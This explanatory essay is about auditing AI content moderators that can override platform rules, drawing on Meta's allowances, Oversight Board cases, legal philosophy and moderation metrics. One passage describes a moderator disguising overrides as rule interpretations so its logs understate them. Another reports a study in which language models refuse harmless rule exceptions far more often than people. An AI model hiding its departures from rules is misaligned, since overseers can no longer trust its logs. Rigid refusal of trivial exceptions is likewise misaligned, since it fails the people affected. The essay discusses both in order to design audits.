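# Auditing AI content moderators that may override written rules

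## What content moderators decide, and how AI came to do it

Content moderators decide which posts an online platform will carry. Large platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok publish rules on what people may post, and use both human reviewers and software to apply them. Most decisions are routine, but a few posts break a rule that was written without such posts in mind, and some moderators can let them stay up anyway. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, now do a growing part of this work. If a platform lets an LLM set a rule aside, someone has to check whether it treats similar cases the same way, whether it makes exceptions more readily for some groups of people than for others, and whether its decisions shift over time.

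### From report to appeal

A moderator starts from the written policy, the published or internal rules on what the platform allows and forbids. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes its policy as the Community Standards and gives its reviewers more detailed internal guidelines on how to interpret them.

Software usually checks a post before a human moderator does. As Meta described the process in late 2024, its automated systems check new posts against its standards and remove most violating content before anyone reports it. When a user does report a post, software may decide the case on its own. Otherwise the post goes into a queue for human review, which Meta orders by how much harm the post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule.

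Each human reviewer then works through a queue. Reviewers can judge some posts at a glance, but others need context. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of bullying, since the same words can be a joke between friends or an attack. Posts that need context go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can escalate a case to specialists on the company's Global Operations or Content Policy teams.

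Meta can remove a post, show it to fewer people, or attach a warning or other information, a set of actions it calls "remove, reduce and inform". A removal can also count as a strike against the account. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts* policy, the first strike usually brings only a warning. People can appeal unless there are extreme safety concerns, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, and the company restores posts it finds it removed wrongly. A small number of cases go on to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company.

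In one of those cases, a Facebook user asked for donated drugs and medical supplies during a national shortage. The April 2022 post, on the page of a Sri Lankan medical trade union, included an image, a "donate" button and a link for donors. Sri Lanka imports 85 percent of its medical supplies and had run out of foreign currency to pay for them. According to the Oversight Board's *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023), the post broke Meta's rule on restricted goods, which forbids asking for pharmaceutical drugs. The rule allows posts that discuss whether drugs are affordable or accessible, but Meta's internal examples of such posts include a $5 discount on a prescription, and the Board found that the union's appeal did not fit the exception. Taking the post down while hospitals were running out of medicine would have worked against the rule's stated purpose, which is to encourage safety and deter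 harmful activity.

Nobody reported the post, although it had more than 80,000 views. Meta's staff found it while monitoring the crisis, and it went through two escalations before it reached the Content Policy team. On April 27 Meta issued a temporary exception, which it calls a "spirit of the policy" allowance, for all posts seeking or offering donated drugs in Sri Lanka, and it kept renewing the exception until November 10. Frontline reviewers applied the exception, but only Meta's internal teams can create one, and only on escalation.

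The Board upheld the decision to leave the post up, but it saw reasons for the rule. It cited the World Health Organization's warning that donated drugs may be expired or badly stored, and noted that people could misuse drugs they obtained this way.

### Why frontline reviewers get so little discretion

Discretion is the authority to choose between outcomes when the rules do not settle the matter or may be set aside. A frontline reviewer who saw the union's post before April 27 would normally have had to remove or escalate it, however obvious the need. In *CoPE*, a paper presenting a small language model for moderation, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explain why platforms work this way. Samidh Chakrabarti previously led the civic integrity team at Facebook, and Dave Willner led trust and safety at OpenAI. Their account rests on such experience, not a survey of platforms, though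 Meta's handling of the Sri Lankan post matches it closely.

Volume is part of the explanation. Specialists can account for unusual cases because they broadly understand what the platform is trying to achieve, but they work too slowly to examine more than a tiny fraction of posts. Most posts are also too repetitive to merit careful examination. Most decisions are therefore made by frontline reviewers, who are "largely not *allowed* to use discretion", and by machine-learning models, which the paper describes as incapable of it.

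The other part is predictability. When thousands of people apply one policy, personal judgement adds variation, and two users with near-identical posts get different answers. Platforms respond by writing black-and-white rules for frontline reviewers. Without these rules, the variation would also spread into the moderation software, which is trained on reviewers' decisions. (Meta wrote in 2024 that it used every reviewer decision in this way.) The rules get longer as policy teams try to anticipate new edge cases, and they often specify when reviewers should escalate a post. A post like the Sri Lankan one has to wait until somebody with more authority notices it.

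### Trained classifiers and prompted models

Until recently, the software in this system was mostly a set of trained classifiers. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify, describes how platforms build one. Experts turn the policy into guidelines, and human annotators use them to label a large set of posts as violating or not. A training program then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until the outputs fit the labels. The finished model can judge new posts.

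Such a classifier never takes the policy itself as input and learns only from the pattern in the labels. If the platform changes a rule, some of the old labels become wrong, and Palla and colleagues note that relabeling them is often impractical.

An LLM can take the policy as text. *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) describes the simplest version for practitioners. Staff write a policy document and give it to the model with the post to be judged, as a prompt, which is the input the model responds to. For the union's post, the prompt would contain the rule against asking for drugs, its exceptions, and the post. To permit donations during a shortage, staff could add a sentence to the prompt without changing the model.

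In early 2024, Willner and Chakrabarti thought general-purpose LLMs were too slow and too expensive for live moderation. That objection no longer holds. Their own 2025 model, CoPE, is about 1 percent of the size of the largest models and answers in less than a fifth of a second.

A prompt can also include a rule's purpose, which makes it possible to conceive of an AI moderator with the power to override rules. But a model that reads policies does not automatically have that power, and CoPE's designers worked hard to keep it out. They trained the model on many contradictory policies, so that the same post was labeled "violating" under one and "not violating" under another. General notions of harm did not help in that training, and the model could succeed only by following the text supplied. It outputs only a single 0 or 1. Given Meta's drug rule and the union's post, a faithful answer would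 be "violating". The model could not add that removing the post would be a bad idea, so a platform that wants exceptions has to build in a way to make them.

Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's decisions. Palla and colleagues took 2,115 requests that users had typed into a music service's playlist tool, with labels from the service's moderators, and had GPT-4o-mini sort them under several versions of the same policy. The versions differed in punctuation, length or layout, but hardly in meaning. Two of them had nearly the same overall accuracy, 78.9 and 79.0 percent, but produced different decisions on some of the same requests. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even then, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. Auditors still face the risk that a steady accuracy figure can hide changes in who gets which decision.

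### Counting mistakes and disagreements

A *false positive* is a post that the moderator wrongly treats as a violation, and a *false negative* is a violation that the moderator misses. If 100 posts in a batch of 1,000 break the rules, and a moderator removes 90 of them along with 20 harmless ones, there are 20 false positives and 10 false negatives. Two related figures appear in most technical papers: precision, the share of removals that were right (90 of 110, or 82 percent), and recall, the share of violations caught (90 of 100).

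Systems with similar overall scores can err in opposite directions. On one hate-speech test, Chakrabarti and colleagues measured 89 percent precision and 93 percent recall for CoPE, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had 97 percent precision and 78 percent recall. GPT-4o flagged fewer harmless posts but missed more hateful ones.

All of these figures depend on who decides the right answer. Leaving the union's post up is a false negative if the answer key follows the letter of the rule, while taking it down is a false positive if the key follows the rule's purpose. A moderator that makes justified exceptions will therefore score worse on a test whose key has no exceptions.

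Other measures compare two decision-makers with each other and need no answer key. *Percentage agreement* is the share of cases that both decide the same way. Say reviewers A and B each judge the same 100 posts:

| | B removes | B leaves up |
|---|---|---|
| A removes | 5 | 5 |
| A leaves up | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 posts, so percentage agreement is 90 percent. That sounds better than it is. Each reviewer removes only one post in ten, and two people who removed posts at that rate by lottery would still agree 82 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), mostly by both leaving things alone. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

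kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters a great deal for exceptions because they are rare. If two moderators each grant one exception per 100 posts, but never to the same post, they agree on 98 percent of posts, but their kappa is slightly below zero.

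Two reviewers often judge entirely different posts, and *random assignment* makes it fair to compare them. Suppose a platform randomly assigns 500 posts about medicines to each of two reviewers, and one removes 60 percent while the other removes 40 percent. Both received much the same mix of posts, so a gap that large must come mainly from the reviewers. Meta's ordinary workflow routes difficult posts by language and subject instead, so a reviewer with a high removal rate there may simply have been sent worse posts.

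### Meta's change of system in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would move content enforcement to "more advanced AI systems" and rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its human reviewers. The new tools are built on LLMs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said it would deploy each system only after that system had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts, and the Community Standards would not change. Meta said that in an early test the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes.

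By June, Meta had handed about half of its human review requests to LLMs and planned to exceed 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that The Decoder summarised in *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*, drew on the same report and added that appeals usually go to human reviewers. Two other details in The Decoder's summary matter for an audit. Meta trains the models on reviewers' past decisions, so the models may have learned the rules partly from precedent, as a classifier does, whatever their prompts contain. Meta had also been using Google's Gemini for the work but had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, so the model making the decisions can change while the published rules stay the same.

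*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays complaints from Meta employees that the Guardian published in November. They said the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, and that users find it harder than before to get mistakes fixed. Some teams were down to half or two-thirds of their former size. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Meta rejected the criticism, saying that in its latest tests the AI systems on average made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10 percent more actual violations.

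The two accounts may well be compatible. The employees' accounts are evidence that certain failures happen, but not of how often. Meta's number is an average, which can improve while results in smaller languages get worse. It is also relative, meaning that the AI makes 87 mistakes where human reviewers would make 100. Meta does not say in its statement how many decisions those mistakes came from, or whether the answer key followed the letter of the rules or their purpose. Without that information, readers can tell little from the 13 percent about how well the AI handles posts like the Sri Lankan one.

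Even a low error rate produces many errors at this scale. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items posted in a quarter, and 0.1 percent of just 100 billion is 100 million.

The Oversight Board's co-chairs had responded to the March announcement within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages, but worried about LLMs in effect deciding what people may say. They called for regular audits based on actual performance and asked Meta to publish its test results.

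On October 1 the Board opened a research project, announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It invited public comments on topics including when an AI system should hand a case to a person, how such systems compare with classifiers and human reviewers, and "recommended ways to test and audit" them. The announcement reports no findings. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and plans to draw on that access in a report for the whole industry.

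## What counts as overriding a rule

Auditing overrides requires counting them, which is hard because the outcome of a case doesn't show whether a rule was overridden. The Sri Lankan union's post stayed on Facebook, but a post can stay up for several reasons, and setting a rule aside is only one of them.

The *rule verdict* is the decision that the best reading of the written policy gives for a post, including any exceptions the policy spells out, before anyone considers making a further one. An *override* is a final decision that the moderator knows differs from the rule verdict and has the authority to make. There is nothing to override if the policy gives no verdict, and a moderator who doesn't realise that the decision differs has made a mistake. A frontline reviewer who left the union's post up out of sympathy before April 27 would have been disobeying the policy, because they had no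 authority to depart from it.

It is hard to establish that an AI system overrode a rule "knowingly", because asking an LLM what it knows doesn't settle the question. For practical purposes, an audit can count a decision as an override if the system produced a rule verdict, then produced a different final decision, and marked the difference as deliberate.

A moderator could have reached the decision to leave the union's post up in five ways:

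| Route | How the moderator gets there |
|---|---|
| Interpreting a vague term | Decides that "asks for pharmaceutical drugs" means asking for personal use, so a hospital appeal falls outside it |
| Applying a written exception | Decides that the post discusses whether drugs are accessible, which the rule allows |
| Weighing two conflicting rules | Finds a second rule (invented here) that protects appeals for disaster relief, and gives it priority |
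| Making a mistake | Misses the donation link and takes the post for news about the shortage |
| Overriding | Finds that the post breaks the rule, and leaves it up anyway |

An auditor who sees only the final decision cannot tell these apart. Meta took the last route, but whether the written exception applied was less clear than that suggests. An ordinary reader of the published rule might well think that an appeal during a shortage qualifies. The Oversight Board ruled this out because of examples in internal guidelines, which users cannot see. So whether a decision is an override can depend on which text the auditor reads. The right text is the published standards for judging what users could expect, and the internal guidelines for judging whether moderators followed their instructions.

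Meta's policy staff made one decision to permit drug appeals in Sri Lanka, and frontline reviewers then applied it to each post. Because those reviewers were following an instruction, it seems best to count this as one override and to report separately how many posts it affected.

### Open texture and two kinds of discretion

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why some cases have no clear verdict. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. General words like "vehicle" have a core of settled cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, a feature Hart called *open texture*. The doubtful cases arise because the people who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and have not worked out what they would want in cases they never imagined. Hart thought a judge has to choose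 in these cases.

Open texture accounts for interpretation, but the union's post raised a different problem. Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, gave a closer parallel in a 1958 reply to an earlier essay by Hart. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but hardly anyone would think the rule was meant to keep it out.

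Fuller held that nobody can say what a rule means without asking what it is for, even in easy cases. On that view, the best reading of Meta's drug rule already includes its purpose, so the union's post never broke the rule and Meta overrode nothing. This is a respectable theory of law, but an auditor who adopted it would stop counting such decisions as overrides, though the decisions would be the same. The auditor therefore has to stipulate that a moderator may use a rule's purpose to settle what an unclear word means, but that going against clear words counts as an override, however sensible the decision is.

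Ronald Dworkin's 1967 essay *The Model of Rules* distinguished several meanings of "discretion". If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has *weak* discretion, because applying the order's standard takes judgement. Dworkin also called discretion weak when an official's decision is final. If the lieutenant says to take any five men, the sergeant has *strong* discretion, because the order sets no standard for the choice. Even then, Dworkin added, others can criticise a stupid or malicious choice.

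A reviewer who decides whether an insult is bullying has weak discretion. A power to override a rule can give a moderator weak or strong discretion. If the moderator may set the rule aside only when following it would defeat its stated purpose, its discretion is weak, because the purpose still guides the decision. A moderator that may set the rule aside whenever it sees fit has strong discretion. Overrides made under weak discretion are much easier to check.

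### Three harder posts

During protests in Colombia, media outlets shared a video of alleged police brutality in which a slur can be heard in the background. According to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*, the video broke the hate speech policy, but the company left it up because of its public interest. On that account, Meta overrode its rule. One could just as well say that a ban on hate speech does not cover a slur that a news camera happened to pick up, in which case Meta was interpreting the rule in Hart's fringe. A workable test is to ask several careful readers who have no power to make exceptions whether the post breaks the policy. If they disagree, the policy does not settle the case, and the moderator who decides it is using discretion rather than overriding a rule.

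Another video on the same page showed uniformed men beating and mocking prisoners of war. A Meta rule forbids revealing the identity of such prisoners. Meta weighed the prisoners' safety and dignity against the value of the footage to campaigns and legal proceedings, and left the video up behind a warning screen. This was also an override, because only the prisoners' protection was a rule. Meta considered the public interest under a general power to make exceptions. If the Community Standards had also required moderators to keep evidence of war crimes online, Meta would have been choosing between two rules.

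The hardest of the three cases involves a torn passport. The Oversight Board's *Showing Passport Biodata in News Reporting* (2026) describes a photograph of it that a German news agency posted in August 2025, with the data page visible. The owner, whom Russia had convicted of treason and later released in a prisoner swap, had torn up the passport at a press event. Meta forbids posts that contain such identifying information, even the poster's own. Several human reviewers found a violation, but a group of policy experts then left the post up because they considered it newsworthy.

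That sequence fits the definition of an override very well. But the privacy policy also lets Meta allow private information that has become public through news coverage. If the experts had relied on that line alone, they would have been applying a written exception. The Board treated the ban as having no exceptions and the decision as an override. Its members still disagreed about whether the override was right. The majority thought the man had chosen publicity as part of his protest, while a minority thought the risk of identity theft and other attacks outweighed the public interest.

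The Board also asked Meta to write an exception for adults who reveal their own details as political speech. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table that the company updated in August 2026, lists this as something it will implement in part. Once the exception exists, leaving up such a post will no longer be an override. A platform's override rate can therefore fall because it improved its rules, with no change in what users see. (The news agency's photograph might still need an override, since the agency was posting somebody else's passport.)

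### The "spirit of the policy" allowance

According to Meta's *Policies*, each Community Standard opens with a "Policy Rationale" that sets out its aims, followed by specific rules on what people may not post. The "spirit of the policy" allowance lets a post stay up when removing it under a strict reading of those rules would conflict with the rationale and the company's values. A *narrow* allowance covers one post, while a *scaled* allowance, like the one for Sri Lanka, covers every post that meets certain conditions.

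For Sri Lanka, Meta argued that the shortage had become a danger to safety, which the drug rule was supposed to protect. It cited news coverage, economic analysis and statements by reputable medical authorities. The first allowance ran for two weeks. Meta stopped renewing it after new donations, credit lines and government spending had eased the shortage, because it thought the risk of abuse now outweighed the remaining benefit.

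The Oversight Board upheld the decision because it thought the acute need outweighed the risks of donated drugs, and local authorities and aid organisations could deal with storage and misuse. It judged that removing such appeals would have restricted speech disproportionately when people's health and lives were at stake. The Board also accepted the power in general, because it thought a company that moderates at this scale needs some catch-all allowance to prevent clear injustices.

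The Board objected to how Meta ran the allowance. The Community Standards did not mention it, so users could not know it existed. Meta did not tell people who reported a post that it stayed up because of an allowance. When the Board asked what criteria Meta used to start and end an allowance, Meta answered that they varied with the policy and the crisis. The Board called "secret, discretionary exemptions" incompatible with Meta's human rights responsibilities. In Dworkin's terms, Meta had weak discretion because it had a standard to apply, the policy rationale, but without criteria outsiders could hardly tell this from strong discretion.

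Meta was also unsure where its exception applied. It said the exception covered the Sri Lankan market and, because of how it routes posts, might also cover posts in Sinhala from other countries. It did not mention posts from abroad in Tamil, Sri Lanka's other official language, which Tamil and Muslim minorities largely speak. The Board warned of inadvertent discrimination but did not find that Meta had removed appeals in Tamil.

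Meta told the Board that, besides Sri Lanka, it had allowed appeals for medicines in Cuba for three months, in Lebanon for nine months, and in Ukraine since February 2022. During the COVID-19 pandemic it had made similar allowances for oxygen or particular drugs in Afghanistan, Indonesia, Myanmar, India and Nepal. The Board responded that a company that keeps using an allowance for the same purpose should consider writing it into the rule. This seems right, and it is also useful to an auditor, because a cluster of similar overrides is evidence that the rule is missing an exception.

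The Board recommended that Meta explain the allowance in the Community Standards, notify people who report a post that benefits from it, publish the criteria and past scaled allowances, and publish overall numbers. Meta refused to send the notifications. More than three years later, its August 2026 table lists the other three recommendations as in progress. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it was still considering how best to share information about these decisions.

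### Newsworthiness and "Ignore all rules"

Meta does publish numbers for its other general exception, the newsworthiness allowance. It introduced this in October 2016, after worldwide criticism for removing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The allowance lets a post stay up when its public interest outweighs the risk of harm. Staff consider, among other things, whether a country is at war or holding an election, whether the speech concerns politics, and whether the press there is free. Meta has documented these totals:

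| Year from June 1 | Allowances | For politicians | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 68 | 13 | not published |
| 2022–23 | 69 | 9 | 17 |
| 2023–24 | 32 | 14 | 6 |
| 2024–25 | 44 | 20 | 6 |

These are tiny numbers at Meta's scale. Politicians' share rose from 13 percent in the second year to about 45 percent in the last two, which could mean favouritism, more elections, or a change in which cases reach the experts. The table cannot show which, because Meta does not say how many posts it considered and refused, or how many posts each scaled allowance covered. In the passport case, the Board asked Meta to explain how it weighs the factors, but Meta declined.

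When the Board wanted more reviewers to be able to apply exceptions, Meta replied that it had kept such decisions with a small group because quality and consistency suffer when larger groups make them. It made a similar point about the passport, adding that people could claim to be protesting as a pretext for exposing someone else's details. An AI moderator would remove the shortage of expert time, since it could consider an exception for every post that breaks a rule, but it would not necessarily apply exceptions consistently.

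Wikipedia lets any editor override a rule. Its one-sentence policy, *Ignore all rules*, reads: "If a rule prevents you from improving or maintaining Wikipedia, ignore it." Citing the policy doesn't settle a dispute, according to an explanatory page. An editor who ignores a rule has to justify the result if somebody objects, and editors then decide by consensus. This works because anyone can inspect almost every edit in a public history and undo it. Social media platforms have nothing comparable for moderation decisions, so an AI moderator given the same freedom there would lack that check.

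### Sparing a post and punishing one

So far every override has spared a post that broke a rule. A moderator could also override the rules by removing a post that they permit. Suppose a platform bans posting home addresses but has no rule about daily routines, and somebody posts when a local doctor, who has received threats, leaves her clinic. A moderator with a general power to prevent bad results might take the post down, and many people would approve.

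The user, however, could not have known that the post was forbidden. Fair notice is the principle that people should be able to find out what a rule requires before they are penalised for breaking it. The Oversight Board bases its version on international human rights law, which requires rules that restrict expression to be precise enough for people to adjust their behaviour. The Board also quotes the UN Human Rights Committee, which says such rules "may not confer unfettered discretion" on the people who enforce them. Meta treats its published policy updates as notice to users. A punishing override in effect creates a new rule for one person and applies it to something they have already done. On Facebook, a removal can also bring a strike.

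The Sri Lanka ruling shows the asymmetry between leaving up prohibited posts and removing permitted ones. The Oversight Board found that the unpublished allowance fell short of the standard of clear and accessible rules, but let it stand because it permitted more speech. The Board could hardly have done the same for an unpublished power to remove permitted posts. Both of Meta's general allowances only let it leave up posts that its rules prohibit.

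Overrides that spare a post can still hurt people. The passport's owner might suffer identity theft, and someone who reports a post that plainly breaks a rule has some claim to see the rule enforced. But a platform cannot write a rule for every new danger in advance, and the doctor should not have to wait for one. The platform can reduce the problem by publishing that it has an emergency power and the conditions for using it, removing the post without a strike, and then writing a rule. In its decision on Donald Trump's suspension, the Board asked Meta for a published policy on novel situations where its regular processes would not prevent imminent harm. Such a policy gives users some notice, though less than a rule would.

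An audit should report posts wrongly left up separately from posts wrongly removed. If a moderator makes 50 errors of each kind, the number of posts online is the same as if it had made none, even though it treated 100 posts wrongly.

An audit can also miss punishing overrides entirely. If a policy contains a broad term such as "harmful", almost any removal can be justified as an interpretation of that term.

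### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Lawyers have long argued about discretion but haven't measured it much in this way. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) proposed a formal scheme for measuring it in AI systems. They studied how developers train chatbots, where an annotator (a person or a model) picks the better of two possible answers to a prompt. They asked how much the developer's stated principles settle that choice.

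For a pair of answers, each principle *c* in a set *C* gets a value Pref_c: 1 if it favours the first answer, −1 if it favours the second, and 0 if it favours neither. The annotator *a* gets a value Pref_a in the same way. Exactly one of the following then holds:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and no principle favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different answers.
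- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

Under consensus the principles settle the matter and leave no room for discretion. Conflict calls for a choice between principles. Under indifference the annotator can choose freely, but no principle explains the choice. *Discretion arbitrariness* is how often an annotator goes against a consensus:

DA(a) = Pr( some c in C has Pref_a × Pref_c = −1 | consensus, and Pref_a ≠ 0 )

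The product is −1 when the annotator and a principle favour different answers. For example, if the principles reach consensus on 400 pairs, and an annotator states a preference on 380 of them and picks the disfavoured answer 76 times, the arbitrariness is 76 ÷ 380, or 20 percent.

Buyl and colleagues applied this to two public sets of comparisons, one from Anthropic (HH-RLHF) and one from Peking University (PKU-SafeRLHF). They used 21 principles, such as not endorsing cruelty and being as helpful as possible. Conflicts made up only 15 to 20 percent of pairs, and the rest were consensus or indifference. Arbitrariness varied widely:

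| Annotator | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Humans (overall preference) | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3 8B (before further training) | 66.1% | 48.2% |
| Mistral-7B (before further training) | 8.0% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The paper attributes GPT-4o's superb score to the fact that the researchers used GPT-4o to decide what each principle favoured, then scored it against those decisions. The other rows have a milder form of the same problem, because they measure disagreement with GPT-4o's reading of the principles, and some of that disagreement may be GPT-4o's error. The human annotators had also never seen these 21 principles as instructions, since the researchers introduced them afterwards. The 28.9 percent is therefore weak evidence that people ignore rules in front of them, and "arbitrary" is a harsh word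 for it. All the models are old by now, and their scores are little guide to current ones.

The scheme is still useful for content moderation, although moderators usually judge single posts rather than compare pairs. Consensus corresponds to a clear rule verdict, conflict to two rules that support different verdicts, and indifference to a policy that does not cover the post. The arbitrariness score counts justified overrides, careless mistakes and plain disobedience alike, so it is not an override rate. To separate them, an auditor also needs to know whether the moderator recognised the rule verdict and had the power to depart from it.

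The paper measures conflicts using *principle supremacy*, the share of conflicts between two principles in which the annotator sides with the first. This measure doesn't require a right answer. If a moderator favours safety over free expression in 80 percent of such conflicts one month and 50 percent the next, something has changed, regardless of which figure is better.

### The argument that nobody can audit an override

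There is a simple argument that auditing overrides is impossible:

1. To check a decision is to compare it with a standard that somebody fixed beforehand.
2. For a content moderator, that standard is the written policy.
3. An override, by definition, departs from what the written policy gives.
4. So every override fails the comparison, and the comparison cannot separate good overrides from bad ones.
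5. No other standard is available. If somebody had written down when to depart from the rule, that would be an exception in the policy, and using it would not be an override.
6. Therefore nothing remains to check an override against.

Step 4 is correct, but step 5 is too strong. It assumes that any standard must determine the answer, but in what Dworkin calls weak discretion, a standard applies without determining it. Meta's policy rationale did not determine the Sri Lanka allowance, but it would have counted heavily against an allowance for people selling stolen painkillers.

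Some checks compare a decision with a rule, and others compare decisions with each other. Suppose an AI moderator leaves up a Sinhala post asking for donated insulin but removes a faithful Tamil translation of it. An auditor can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing whether such posts should stay up. Researchers who study courts face much the same situation when judges depart from sentencing guidelines.

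A defender of the argument can reply that calling two cases "alike" also takes a standard. It does, but that standard can be much less demanding. If the moderator gets exactly the same post twice and decides differently, the auditor needs no view about posts at all. If only the language has changed, the auditor needs only the premise that language should not matter here, and people who disagree bitterly about drug donations can agree on that. The reply is stronger when the cases differ more. Whether an appeal from a trade union is like an appeal from an anonymous account is open to dispute, since the second may well be a scam.

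An auditor can still check whether the rule verdict was correct, whether the moderator had the power to override that particular rule, and whether it stayed within any limits on that power. For instance, a platform might not allow any overrides for child sexual abuse material, in which case a single override there is a failure whatever the reasons.

The argument therefore proves a narrower conclusion than the one stated. A moderator could allow every advertisement for illegal painkillers, in every language and on every run, and still pass all the comparisons between cases. To find that fault, someone would have to judge whether the exceptions are good ones, and neither kind of check includes that judgement.

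### Why the rule verdict should come first

All of this requires a rule verdict reached before anyone considers an exception. The passport case shows how human reviewers can do this. The first reviewers, who could not grant a newsworthiness allowance, found a violation. Policy experts started from that finding and decided to leave the post up, so nobody had to work out later whether they had interpreted the rule or overridden it.

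If the same moderator interprets a rule and decides whether to override it, the desired result can affect how it reads the rule. A moderator that already favors keeping the union's post up will find it easy to decide that the post "discusses accessibility". The outcome may be fine, but the override is recorded as an interpretation, and the auditor never sees it. Suppose that 1,000 posts break a rule and a moderator deliberately spares 20 of them, an override rate of 2 percent. If it records 15 of those 20 as "no violation", the log shows 5 overrides among 985 violations, or about 0.5 percent. The log omits three quarters of the overrides, so the moderator appears to follow the rule more often than it does.

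An LLM can do this without anything we would call a motive. Each part of its answer depends on the text before it, so if the prompt asks for both a rule verdict and a good outcome, the request for a good outcome can affect the verdict. Asking for the verdict first in the same answer helps only partly, because the model has already read the instruction about exceptions. A cleaner design gets the verdict from a separate run, using a prompt that contains the policy and the post but does not mention exceptions, and stores it before the second run begins.

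Using the same model for the verdict and the decision is a problem even in separate runs. If the model misreads a rule, it will probably misread it both times, and the verdict and decision in the log will match. GPT-4o's score of under 1 percent in the study by Buyl and colleagues illustrates how good a model can look when its own judgements are the standard.

A different model can supply the verdict. CoPE, the small policy-following model, is a natural candidate because it has no way to make exceptions. But this second model will make its own errors, and overrides are rare. Suppose it misreads the rules on 30 of every 1,000 posts, while the moderator overrides them on 2 and otherwise follows them perfectly. The two systems will then differ on about 32 posts, and some 94 percent of those differences will be the second model's errors, not overrides.

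Auditors therefore have to compare the independent verdict with the moderator's own statement that it is overriding a rule, and have people read a sample of the cases where the two differ. These readers should also check some cases where the two agree, since two models trained on similar text can misread a rule in the same way. They should see the policy and the post but not the final decision, which may sway them too.

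## How often AI systems depart from rules, and whether departures help

Auditors need some idea of how many overrides to expect. The closest evidence comes from customer service and law, not content moderation, and it suggests that language models rarely set a rule aside unless trained to. Whether they should do so more often is harder to determine, because that requires a way to tell good overrides from bad ones.

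### One cent over the limit

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave the same ten scenarios to 303 people in the United States and to 13 language models. Each scenario states a rule, describes a case that breaks it, and asks for a yes or no. In one, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. In another, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs more. Each scenario has six versions that differ in one detail, such as the price of the flour, which ranges from $10.01 to $25. Each person answered one randomly chosen version of each scenario, while the models answered every version repeatedly.

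People made exceptions readily when the breach was trivial or the rule would hurt someone:

| Case | People who made the exception |
|---|---|
| Buying flour at one cent over the limit | 92.3% |
| Running a red light to help someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
| Giving food stamps at once to a family one dollar over the income limit | 79.1% |
| Taking back the torn shirt | 72.7% |
| Delivering a pizza 0.01 miles outside the delivery area | 59.6% |
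| Delivering a pizza 15 miles outside the delivery area | 9.4% |

The models refused nearly every time, and the size of the breach made little difference. Ten scenarios, each in six versions, allowed 60 comparisons between people and each developer's models. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) in all 60 comparisons, than Anthropic's (Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5) in 58, than Meta's (Llama 3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout) in 55, and than Google's (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite) in 48.

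The scenarios leave little to interpret, which makes them a cleaner test than most real posts. The prompt states that the shirt is not in its original condition, and $10.01 is clearly more than $10. But the prompts generally do not say whether the person or model has authority to make exceptions, so taking back the torn shirt may not count as an override. The experiment therefore measures how readily people and models depart from a rule when nobody has told them whether they may. A model explicitly given the power to override rules might depart from them more often.

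All 13 models are also old. The evidence on newer models comes from a different task, a legal experiment described below, and suggests the same conclusion.

### Training changes more than instructions do

DiSorbo and colleagues tried several ways of making the models more flexible. The simplest was to add a sentence telling the model to decide within an ethical framework. Under consequentialism, which judges actions by their results and might be expected to favor buying the flour, GPT-4o still refused to buy it. Its justification was that the friend might be upset about the extra cent and trust would suffer. Under a framework based on duties, it also refused, this time on the ground that following the instruction was a duty.

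Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step slightly narrowed the average gap between its refusal rate and people's, from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points across the 60 versions.

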